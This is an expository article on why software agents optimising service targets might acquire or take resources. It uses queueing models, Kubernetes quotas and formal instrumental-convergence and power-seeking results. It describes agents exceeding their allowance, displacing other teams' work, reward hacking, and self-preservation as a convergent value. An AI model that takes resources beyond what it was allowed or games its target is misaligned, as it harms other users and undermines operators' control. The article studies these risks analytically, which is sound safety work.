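# Resource acquisition by software agents that optimise measurable targets

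## Service-level objectives, software agents and instrumental goals

In the study of artificial intelligence, resource acquisition means that a software agent gains control of more computing power, money, access or other means than its operators gave it. The subject draws on both the engineering of online services and AI safety. Companies that run online services set numerical targets for speed and reliability, and increasingly leave software to meet them. AI safety theorists have argued that agents with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, a thesis called instrumental convergence. For example, a program designed to keep a website fast could obviously use extra machines, some of which may be running someone else's work. Developers have reported AI agents stopping one another's jobs.

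### Targets for a service

The standard vocabulary for such targets comes from *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running. A service-level indicator measures how well a service works. Common indicators are latency (the time a service takes to respond), the error rate and the number of requests handled per second. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing the indicator as good events divided by all events, so that 0% means nothing works and 100% means nothing is broken. One example is the share of requests answered within 300 milliseconds.

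A service-level objective, or SLO, is a target value for an indicator over a stated period, such as answering 99% of requests within 300 milliseconds over 30 days. A service-level agreement is a contract with users that attaches consequences to missing the objective. Google's engineers tell the two apart by asking what happens when the target is missed. If there is no explicit consequence, the document is an objective, whatever its title. *Managing the End-to-End Lifecycle of Global Service Policies* (Rosu and Dan, 2005), an IBM research report, includes a sample agreement for an online shopping catalogue. The provider promises to answer 98% of requests within two seconds at peak times, with a penalty of one dollar for each late transaction.

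The error budget is the amount of failure an objective permits, or 100% minus the objective. Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so an availability objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Under the same objective, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and one outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half the budget. Google's product teams release new versions until the budget runs out, then pause releases and work on stability.

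Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because exceeding it requires machines and engineers' time for extra reliability that users would hardly notice. People follow this as a convention, but the number 99.9% does not by itself set an upper limit for software. A programmer can encode the same objective as a threshold to reach or as a score to keep increasing.

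Indicators are also proxies for what users experience. Delay at the user's device is often more relevant than delay at the server, but engineers may only be able to measure the latter, and server logs omit requests that never arrived. Averages can also hide slow requests. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% take twenty times as long, and an alarm on the average would have missed large changes among the slow ones. An indicator can therefore look good while some users get poor service. An indicator for one service also normally contains no information about neighbouring services.

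Engineers use these numbers in a loop. They measure the indicator, compare it with the objective, work out what change would meet the objective, and make that change. If latency is climbing, they might test whether the servers are short of processing power and add more servers if they are. The objective specifies a number but not how to reach it, so the person or software carrying out the third step chooses the means.

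### What makes software an agent

Definitions of an agent range from very broad to rather demanding. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required an agent to act flexibly and autonomously towards its design objectives. According to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), this condition separates an agent from a program that acts in a predefined way. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. In *Agency as a New Organizing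 Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the features that distinguish an agent include persistence and courses of action that the system generates as it goes, in an environment that nobody has fully specified.

An agent here is software that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, over many steps, in pursuit of a goal. This middle definition is more useful than a stricter one, which would exclude much of the automation that continually moves machines between users in today's data centres. How the software chooses its actions matters more than whether it counts as an agent.

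The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as adding a server when more than 1% of requests in the past five minutes took over 300 milliseconds. An engineer wrote both the condition and the response. The rule may still have bad effects on other users, but the engineer could in principle have foreseen them by reading the rule.

A planner uses a model to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, compares them and picks the best. The program in Rosu and Dan's IBM report, which divides machines among several services, is a clear example. For each possible allocation it generates, it obtains a forecast of how each service would perform, combines the resulting penalties into a total, and keeps the allocation with the best total. Because the total covers every service, the program counts both the gain to the service that receives a machine and the loss to the one that gives it up. A planner whose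 total covered only the receiving service would count the gain but not the loss.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, making actions that lead to a higher score more likely. It produces a policy, which maps what the software observes to what it does next. Nobody specifies the actions by hand, and the policy need not contain an explicit forecast. If the software scores better in training runs where it has more computing power, training strengthens whatever behaviour brought the extra power, even if the designers never considered that behaviour.

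AI agents built on language models mix these methods. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that write software. The model reasons about the current state and calls a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool inside a container (a sealed-off working area on the machine), and the result goes back to the model for the next round. Developers also train many of these models with reinforcement learning, so an action may result partly from reasoning during the task and partly from habits learned in training.

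Google has deployed such an agent on its live services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still calls service-level objectives and error budgets the industry standard. It describes a system named AI Operator that investigates an alert, selects a remedy and waits to see whether the alert clears. If it does not, the system investigates again. AI Operator acts alone in minor incidents, but a human engineer must accept its proposals for critical operations.

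### Shared machines and contention

Most programs run on shared infrastructure, meaning machines, files, networks or request allowances that several programs or users draw on. Operators divide it up with quotas. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines, and the *Resource Quotas* section of its manual gives the example of a cluster with 16 processor cores and 32 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. Team A may use 10 cores and 20 GiB, team B may use 4 cores and 10 GiB, and the administrator keeps the remaining 2 cores and 2 GiB in reserve. Kubernetes refuses any new program that would take a team over its quota. This works only while the teams cannot change the quota, and the manual advises administrators to restrict who may edit or delete it.

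Each program within a quota can have a request, which is the share the system reserves for it, and a limit, which is the most the system lets it use. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a program may use more than its request, up to its limit, if its machine has capacity to spare. Using idle capacity is therefore not a violation in itself, though a particular system's rules may forbid it. Online services ration access similarly with rate limits, which cap how many calls a customer may make in a given time, such as 50 a minute.

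Contention is the slowdown or failure that occurs when programs together demand more of a shared resource than is available. Which one occurs depends on the resource. In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) class memory as a hard resource, because a command cannot run without enough of it, and processor time as a soft one, because programs can take turns using it and only slow down. They took 75 tasks that their AI agents had already completed and started them all at once on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, and eleven failed. When a scheduler staggered the commands, all 75 succeeded and the batch finished slightly sooner (3,254 seconds against 3,392). By default, an agent in one container has no information about agents in the others, so it may respond to a shortage by retrying repeatedly, which makes the shortage worse.

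Rate limits cause the same problem. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which eleven coding agents were started on one shared account and three failed with connection errors, although the service had enough capacity to handle all eleven in sequence. The researchers estimate that all eleven would have survived if they had been started five seconds apart. The estimate is based on a single incident, but their simulations are consistent with it. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, every agent finished when five ran together, and every agent failed when ten did. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so the failure rate rose more sharply than it would for agents that wait and retry.

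None of these agents had taken resources beyond those its operators provided. Contention can occur without any resource acquisition, so a slow or failing neighbour is weak evidence that an agent has been acquiring machines.

Better scheduling cannot remove every conflict, because some programs that share a system have opposed needs. Programs that use Google's storage system Bigtable to answer users directly need its request queue to be almost empty, while programs that use it to analyse data in bulk get the most work done if the queue never empties. Google therefore runs separate clusters for the two.

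There is usually spare capacity to acquire as well, because even well-run infrastructure normally leaves some of its users' reserved resources idle. In the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues measured, memory use peaked at about 4 gigabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264 megabytes. An operator who reserves enough for such a peak leaves over 90% of the reservation idle nearly all the time, but if the operator reserves only the average, the system may kill the program mid-task. When Zou and colleagues gave each task a fixed reservation for its peak, all 75 tasks succeeded, but on average 87% of the machine's memory sat unused and the batch took more than twice as long.

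### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and needed a ticket to get there, not because they have an independent urge to buy tickets.

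An agent likewise needs no separate drive to acquire machines and memory, and a search of its code or instructions would not find one. Arbital describes two ways this behaviour could arise. The agent might work out that it achieves more of its goals with more computing power. Or its programmers might add computing power, the score might rise, and reinforcement might then strengthen the related behaviour without the agent working anything out.

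The same goal can be instrumental for a company and final for its software agent. A company sets a response-time objective to keep users content, and it has many other aims, including the health of its other services. An agent that receives only the objective treats it as a final goal. The company's other aims do not affect the agent's choices unless someone introduces them through instructions, training or limits on what the agent can access.

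Resource acquisition is easy to confuse with specification gaming, which is scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. (Researchers also call it reward hacking when the measure is a training reward.) Suppose an agent must keep 99% of responses under 300 milliseconds. If it returns a blank page whenever the real answer would take too long, it games the specification without acquiring anything. If it moves the service onto another team's machines, users get real answers faster and the indicator is accurate. For the service's own users, at least, this is acquisition without gaming. The firm's management might reply that the target was never meant to speed up one service by ruining another, and on that reading the agent has done both. The two cases still need separate treatment, because a better measure of response quality would catch the blank pages but would not stop the agent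 from taking another team's machines.

### Four degrees of resource use

The 16-core cluster can illustrate how far an agent might go to meet a response-time objective if it worked for team A, which has 10 cores.

1. Using its own allowance. The agent spreads its work over team A's 10 cores, or makes the work more efficient. Spare capacity that the rules open to everyone belongs here too.
2. Requesting more. It asks the administrator for the 2 cores in reserve, and the administrator decides.
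3. Taking idle capacity without permission. It runs work on the reserve, or on team B's cores while team B is not using them, though nobody has authorised this.
4. Displacing others. It stops or blocks team B's programs, or crowds them out, and uses what they were using.

Whether an agent's behaviour falls under the third degree or the fourth can change over time. Team B may need cores at nine in the morning that were idle at midnight, and if the agent's work is still running on them, team B has to wait. Kubernetes handles contention between teams first come, first served, and programs already running keep what they have. The fourth degree requires only that the agent take more than its allowance and that another user's work suffer as a result. The agent need not be hostile to team B or even have any representation of it. The eleven agents on the shared account do not meet the conditions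 for the fourth degree, because no one had given them separate allowances to exceed.

A response-time objective specifies a percentage, a number of milliseconds and a time period, but includes nothing about cores, quotas or other teams. When does such a target lead an agent to take idle capacity without permission, or to displace the people and programs already using it?

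## Why taking resources from others can improve a measured target

A service on a shared server slows down when the server has too much work. An agent responsible for the service's speed could obtain more computing power or reduce the other work on the server. If its target measures only its own service's response time, both can produce the same score, although the second leaves another team's requests unanswered. An agent that picks the action with the best score could therefore take computing power from the other team.

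The argument needs four conditions:

1. The target leaves out the costs to others, or gives them too little weight.
2. An action that takes resources from others is available to the agent.
3. The agent can discover this action by search, learning or reasoning.
4. The expected gain from the action exceeds the expected penalty.

If any of these conditions is missing, the argument gives no reason to expect displacement, though a bug or ordinary contention may still harm the neighbour.

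### Two services on one server

The M/M/1 queue, the simplest model in queueing theory, shows roughly how large the gain can be. It has one server, which handles requests in the order they arrive. The times between arrivals and the processing times are random and exponentially distributed, so short times are common and long ones rare. If, on average, λ requests arrive per second and the server can handle μ per second, its spare capacity is μ − λ. This must be above zero, or the queue grows without end.

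Jain (2015), in *Analysis of A Single Queue*, gives the standard results. The response time, from a request's arrival to its completion, also follows an exponential distribution, and the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The 95th percentile is the time that only 5% of requests exceed. Setting the share to 0.05 and solving for t gives

95th-percentile response time = ln 20 / (μ − λ)

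where ln 20, the natural logarithm of 20, is about 2.996.

Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second. The agent's service sends it 40 and a neighbour sends 52, so the spare capacity is 8 and the 95th percentile response time is about 374 milliseconds, which misses the agent's target of 300. If the neighbour's requests stop arriving, for whatever reason, the spare capacity rises to 60 and the response time drops to about 50 milliseconds. Adding capacity for another 52 requests a second, with the neighbour still running, has the same effect.

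| Situation | Capacity | Total load | Spare capacity | 95th percentile | Neighbour's requests answered per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 | 374 ms | 52 |
| Capacity rises by 2 | 102 | 92 | 10 | just under 300 ms | 52 |
| Neighbour's load disappears | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 ms | 0 |
| Capacity rises by 52 | 152 | 92 | 60 | 50 ms | 52 |

The agent's indicator does not include the last column. The neighbour's users also get faster replies with the extra capacity. If the neighbour is gone, 187,200 of its requests go unanswered every hour, while the agent's own response times are the same as before.

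The gain is this large because the server was nearly full. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) warns that people often underestimate how much worse off a server is at 90% busy than at 80%. In the M/M/1 model, the average number of requests waiting or in progress is 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Google's engineers report that services often have a "performance cliff" beyond some level of load. On a quiet server, there is almost no incentive to take resources. If this server could handle 1,000 requests a second, the 95th percentile would be 3.3 milliseconds with the neighbour and 3.1 without it.

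The millisecond figures are only illustrative, because real services usually run on many machines and their traffic may not follow exponential distributions. The exact tie between the two remedies is also specific to this model. In a real system, one remedy would usually perform slightly better, and it might not be the harmless one.

### When a condition is missing

If the agent's target counted the neighbour's unanswered requests as heavily as its own, displacing the neighbour would add 52 failures a second to the score and would be a poor choice. Rosu and Dan's planner likewise includes every service's losses in its total.

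*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The paper proves that if the machine keeps improving its objective until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the world would not yet have settled. On the shared server, the omitted attribute is the number of requests the neighbour completes, which can fall to zero.

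Early results can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Total value rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues.

An incomplete target is not always harmful, however. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an omission matters only if it can make an unacceptable option score highest. If a spare machine always gave better response times than the neighbour's capacity did, an agent could ignore the neighbour's interests and still not take that capacity. Including everything people care about in the objective is not enough to prevent harm, either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that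 care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic objectives still exist. For example, a target could include the neighbour's requests but give them so little weight that they never affect a decision.

The argument also fails if the agent cannot affect the neighbour. For example, a quota that the agent cannot change prevents displacement, even if displacement would greatly improve the score. In the opposite case, Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if an agent gains extra options without giving anything up and keeps the old ones on the same terms, the best score it can attain cannot fall, though it need not rise. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response from their owners.

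An agent may also miss harmful plans, including some it would have preferred, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in a 2025 essay on what would lead an AI system to seek power. A planner compares only the candidates it generates, and reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the agent has tried. More capable agents will probably miss fewer of these plans. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals.

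An agent can also mistake correlation for causation. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that bringing about a state that often accompanies success may not cause success. Suppose the neighbour is quiet at night, when the agent's own traffic is also light. Response times will be better whenever the neighbour is quiet, even if the two services run on separate servers. An agent that relied on this correlation might displace the neighbour and gain nothing.

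### Gains, penalties and alternatives

Whether taking resources from others is worthwhile for an agent depends on its other options. Carlsmith compares an AI system's best harmful option with its best harmless one, taking into account the chance of success, how the system values success and failure, and any objection it has to the steps involved.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for meeting the target and nothing for missing it. Taking resources from others would certainly meet the target but carries a 10% chance of a 5-point penalty, so its expected score is 0.5. If the only alternative is to miss the target, taking the resources is the better choice. But if the agent can ask an administrator for a little more capacity, and the administrator agrees nine times out of ten, asking has an expected score of 0.9 and becomes the better choice, even though the penalty is the same.

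A penalty counts here only if it affects the agent's choices, and a complaint from the neighbour's team to the company might not. But an agent could be unwilling to displace others even when it faces no outside penalty. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure to get away with it. Developers might train an agent to give similar weight to other teams' work.

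Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, makes the comparison precise with an economic model of an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It diverts nothing if the first unit of diverted capacity would raise the proxy score by no more than it would lower expected profit, so an agent can have a flawed objective without acting on it.

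The balance can also depend on what other agents do. In Pinter's numerical example, zero diversion is an equilibrium (an outcome in which every agent's expectations about the others turn out to be right) as long as the weight on the proxy score is at most 0.020, but equilibria with diversion also exist above about 0.0167. When many agents divert capacity, they raise the risk of a loss that hits all firms, which makes useful work less rewarding and diversion relatively more attractive. Pinter's agent takes capacity from its own firm's work rather than from a neighbour, but an agent on a shared server would also weigh the gain from a little more capacity against the downside of taking it.

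### Meeting a threshold or minimising response time

The 300-millisecond target requires spare capacity of 2.996 / 0.3, or about 10 requests a second. The server already has 8 to spare, so it needs only 2 more. Beyond that, an agent that only needs to meet the target gains nothing from extra capacity, at least while the load stays the same.

An agent that minimises response time could save about another 250 milliseconds at that point by removing the neighbour. Also obtaining the 52 requests a second of extra capacity would leave 112 to spare and bring response time down to 27 milliseconds. The returns diminish quickly: 2 more requests a second of capacity save 75 milliseconds when the spare capacity is 8, but only 1.6 milliseconds when it is 60. They never reach zero, so the agent stops only when the drawbacks of acquiring more outweigh the benefit.

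Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to the minimising agent but not to the agent with a threshold. The theorem assumes that more of anything the objective includes always raises the score, whereas a pass-or-fail score stops rising once the agent has passed.

An agent can still meet a threshold by displacing a neighbour's traffic. Cutting the neighbour's requests from 52 to 50 a second would meet the target just as surely as raising capacity by 2. An agent with no other means of passing would have a reason to displace about 4% of the neighbour's traffic, while a minimising agent would have a reason to displace all of it. If neither remedy has a drawback for the agent, a pass-or-fail score gives it no reason to prefer the harmless one, so it may use whichever it finds first. Even a small penalty for displacement would then make adding capacity the better choice. For a minimising agent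 that can add only 2 requests a second of capacity, the penalty has to outweigh a saving of 250 milliseconds.

### Keeping a reserve

An agent with exactly enough capacity can miss its target after a small rise in traffic. If the neighbour's traffic rises from 52 to 53 requests a second, the 95th percentile goes from just under 300 milliseconds to 333, and the agent misses its target again. Engineers have the same problem, and Google advises them to keep a safety margin by setting a stricter target internally than the one they advertise. With an internal target of 250 milliseconds, the agent would need capacity for 4 more requests a second rather than 2. Google also avoids overshooting its targets, partly because of the expense and partly because users come to depend on the performance they actually get. To prevent this, it has occasionally taken an internal service called Chubby offline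 on purpose.

The value of a reserve depends on how uncertain the load is. Suppose the forecast for the next hour is 92 requests a second, with errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The agent's chance of meeting the target then depends on the server's capacity:

| Capacity (requests per second) | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| 102 | 50% |
| 105 | 84% |
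| 108 | 98% |
| 111 | 99.9% |

More capacity always helps a little, because under this distribution no amount makes success certain. Bostrom gives the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to check and recheck that it had made 32, provided that doing so had no relevant downside.

That proviso matters a lot on a shared server. If the agent takes another 3 requests a second of capacity only when they raise its chance of success by at least 1 percentage point, it stops at 111, since the next 3 would add only about 0.1 points. Uncertainty gives the agent with a threshold a reason to take more than the bare minimum, but even a modest penalty for taking capacity keeps the reserve small.

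### Longer time horizons

Acquiring resources usually takes time and effort at the start and brings benefits later. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the system might not have time to obtain and use it. If obtaining it took fifteen minutes, it would be useless for this task, but a system with a 30-day objective could use it for all but the first fifteen of its 43,200 minutes.

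Whether an agent gains by acquiring resources depends on how much weight it gives to later rewards, as well as on the length of the task. In reinforcement learning, designers often multiply a reward by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.9 per minute, a constant benefit that continues forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times its value in the first minute. With a factor of 0.999, it is worth 1,000 times that first-minute value. If acquiring capacity reduces the agent's reward by 50 times the first minute's benefit, only an agent with the higher factor has a reason to do it. Bostrom similarly argues that a very high discount rate (equivalent to a low discount factor) would strongly discourage developing new technology.

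Carlsmith expects many useful tasks to be too short for large-scale resource acquisition to be worthwhile. But an agent can benefit quickly from displacing a little of its neighbour's load. If that load fell by 2 requests a second, the agent's response times would improve almost at once.

A longer period also gives the load more chances to peak. If forecast errors are independent from hour to hour, a capacity of 108 has a 98% chance of meeting the target in any given hour, but only a 58% chance of meeting it in all 24 hours of a day. Raising the capacity to 111 increases the daily figure to 97%. An agent that must never miss the target therefore has more reason to hold a reserve over a day than over an hour. An error budget that permits one bad hour a day weakens this reason, because a capacity of 108 is then enough on about 90% of days.

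Penalties can also come late. If the neighbour's team takes a day to trace the problem and complain, an agent that optimises only the current hour's score has no reason to consider the complaint. An agent that optimises its score over a month would have to weigh the complaint, and the possible loss of its access to the server, against a month of faster responses.

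## The theory of instrumental convergence and its formal results

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with most goals, across a very wide range, would favour some of the same steps, including acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for it informally. Later researchers proved mathematical versions, which apply to fewer situations but make it much clearer what the conclusion depends on.

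### Omohundro's drives

The usual starting point is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that an AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. The paper argues that all computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), so "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted on Arbital).

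*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through the example of a chess robot. Its utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is, rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting more of both. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would serve these subgoals. It is better for the robot to get resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. If somebody already owns them, Omohundro expects the robot to have a motive to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder.

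Harm to others does not lower the robot's score, just as the neighbour's lost traffic did not lower the score of the agent on the shared server. Omohundro's claim is therefore about default behaviour, which designers could change by adding terms for other people's interests to the score.

The argument also assumes that advanced systems maximise expected utility. Omohundro defends this assumption in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Competitors can exploit such preferences for money. A system able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them if the repair didn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave like a rational economic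 agent.

The risk of being exploited is a weak reason to expect today's software to maximise anything. An agent that manages servers, for example, may never meet anyone who tries to exploit it. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never bets or does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker. The case for treating software as a maximiser is stronger if its programmers built it to compare options by score.

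Omohundro derives a drive towards efficiency from the same premises. Developing a better algorithm uses resources once, and the benefit lasts as long as the system runs. A slow service could reach its target by running better code on the machines it already has. By this argument, the agent has reason to improve its code as well as to get more machines, and which it does first depends on the resources each requires.

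### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people pursue many aims, since it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom defines an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Resource acquisition is one of his five examples, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement and better technology. The thesis does not predict which actions agents will take to pursue these values.

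People accumulate wealth partly for status, friends and mates. Bostrom argues that a machine with no social life would still have reason to acquire more resources than it needs to run itself. The value of resources depends on what technology can turn them into, and mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Acquisition would also take little effort, because once a probe can copy itself, a single launch could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to gather resources elsewhere, because it could use them to work out better plans for the planet and to guard it.

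Heavy discounting of the future would not necessarily stop the expansion. The benefits of a probe launched in 100 million years would be worth almost nothing today, but the resources needed to launch it would be discounted by the same factor, because they would also be used in the future.

All this concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. Bostrom adds that agents that can't acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the effort, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. An agent in today's data centres is in roughly that position. It cannot build machines, other teams have already claimed most of those it could reach, and administrators can cut off its access. Very little of the argument about probes applies to such an agent, but the more modest point remains that extra computing power is useful for many tasks when an agent can get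 it easily.

Arbital sets a stricter condition for calling a strategy convergent, which is that the strategy must be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just better than doing nothing. For example, if somebody who wants to go to San Francisco can buy a plane ticket for $20,000 or for $400, the expensive ticket is better than no ticket, but buying it isn't a good plan. Broad strategies meet this condition more easily than narrow ones. Acquiring resources is probably better for most goals than never acquiring any, but there is probably a better strategy than acquiring them by mining with pickaxes.

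Displacement is one of the narrower strategies. Even if most goals favour more computing power, most may not favour taking it from a neighbour, because an agent might be able to request spare machines or use its own more efficiently.

### Taking resources from regions an agent does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives conditions under which an agent will take resources from a part of the world that it does not care about. The model divides the world into n regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and performs one action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent has put there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones.

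When the agent stops, its score is

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and the function Uᵢ gives the value of that state to the agent. The agent follows whichever possible plan has the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value for every state, so that nothing that happens there affects the score directly.

The main results concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that preserves the resources it relies on and also produces something new. The paper's informal example is making solar panels, which eventually generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch is available there using only resources that the agent's best plan leaves free, then at least one optimal plan includes gathering resources from the region. This is a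 weak result, because another optimal plan may leave the region alone.

A second theorem rules out that possibility when the gathered resources let the agent achieve a better result in the other regions than it could without them. In that case, every optimal plan gathers resources from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent whose score depends slightly on the region's state. If the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, the largest difference that the region's state can make to the score, every optimal plan still gathers resources there.

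In the 16-core cluster, team B's cores could be such a region. Suppose team A's agent can score 70 without them and 90 with them, a gain of 20. If the state of team B's work can change the agent's score by at most 15, every optimal plan uses team B's cores. If it can change the score by up to 25, the theorem does not determine whether an optimal plan uses them. Using the cores is still best if the resulting damage to team B's work lowers the agent's score by only 5, but not if it lowers the score by 25.

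Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

In a simple example, an agent can use two regions of three bits each. Its score is the number of 1s in its home region, which starts as 000, and it is indifferent to the other region. Changing a bit to 1 requires burning another bit. If the agent leaves the other region alone, it has to burn one of its home bits to change another, and it finishes with a score of 1. If it burns the other region's three bits, it can change all three home bits to 1s and score 3. Every optimal plan therefore burns all three bits in the other region.

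Giving the agent some concern for the second region does not protect whoever lives there. Suppose the inhabitants want the region to stay at 010. An agent that gives any positive weight to 1s there will destroy this pattern, leaving at most one 0, because it could burn one of two remaining 0s and use the energy to change the other into a 1. Similarly, an agent that manages a cluster could have a goal that involves team B's machines, such as keeping them busy, without having any goal that involves team B's work.

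In the model, abundant resources elsewhere do not ensure that a powerful agent will leave people in peace. An agent that benefits from more of everything would take those resources and the local ones too, unless collecting the local ones uses up more than it gains. On the cluster, the 2 cores in reserve protect team B only if they are enough for the agent, or if taking more has a drawback for it. The agent also trades only as long as trading brings in more than taking would, even though trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. Quotas and administrators' powers may therefore do more to keep an agent cooperative than the usefulness of cooperation does.

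These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the agent finds the best plan with certainty, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model may provide little information about which plans a practical algorithm would find. It also assumes that extra resources never hinder the agent, and that the agent is outside the world it acts on, which makes its computing power awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a makeshift solution in which an agent can normally act only once every hundred turns, and certain resources let it act more often. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that assumptions this specific about the environment give only limited support to a thesis about a "wide range of situations".

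### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies a different model, the Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The paper treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measures it with this formula:

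POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for a goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now.
- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, meaning the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from s onwards.
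- E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution, D, that the modeller chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over the reward there. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ). The formula divides by this sum, which is 9 when γ = 0.9, to turn the total into an average reward per step. POWER is the average reward per step that an agent could get from the next step on, if nobody yet knew what its goal would be.

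Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a state that the agent can never leave, it receives the same reward for ever, and POWER is the average of one such number, 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, POWER is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. With k states to choose from it is k / (k + 1):

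| Permanent outcomes to choose from | POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.92 |

A second option adds 0.17, but an eleventh adds less than 0.01. On average over goals, an agent that already has many options gains little from another.

The options also have to be usable when the agent needs them. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in the first state or visit a second, but it must return after each visit. If the second state is better, the agent can be there only every other step. With γ = 0.9, POWER is about 0.59, compared with 0.67 if the agent could stay in either state.

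### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to outcome A, and the right branch leads to a further choice among outcomes B, C and D. Every outcome is permanent, and the agent is far-sighted enough that only the final outcome matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is therefore on the right branch with probability 3/4.

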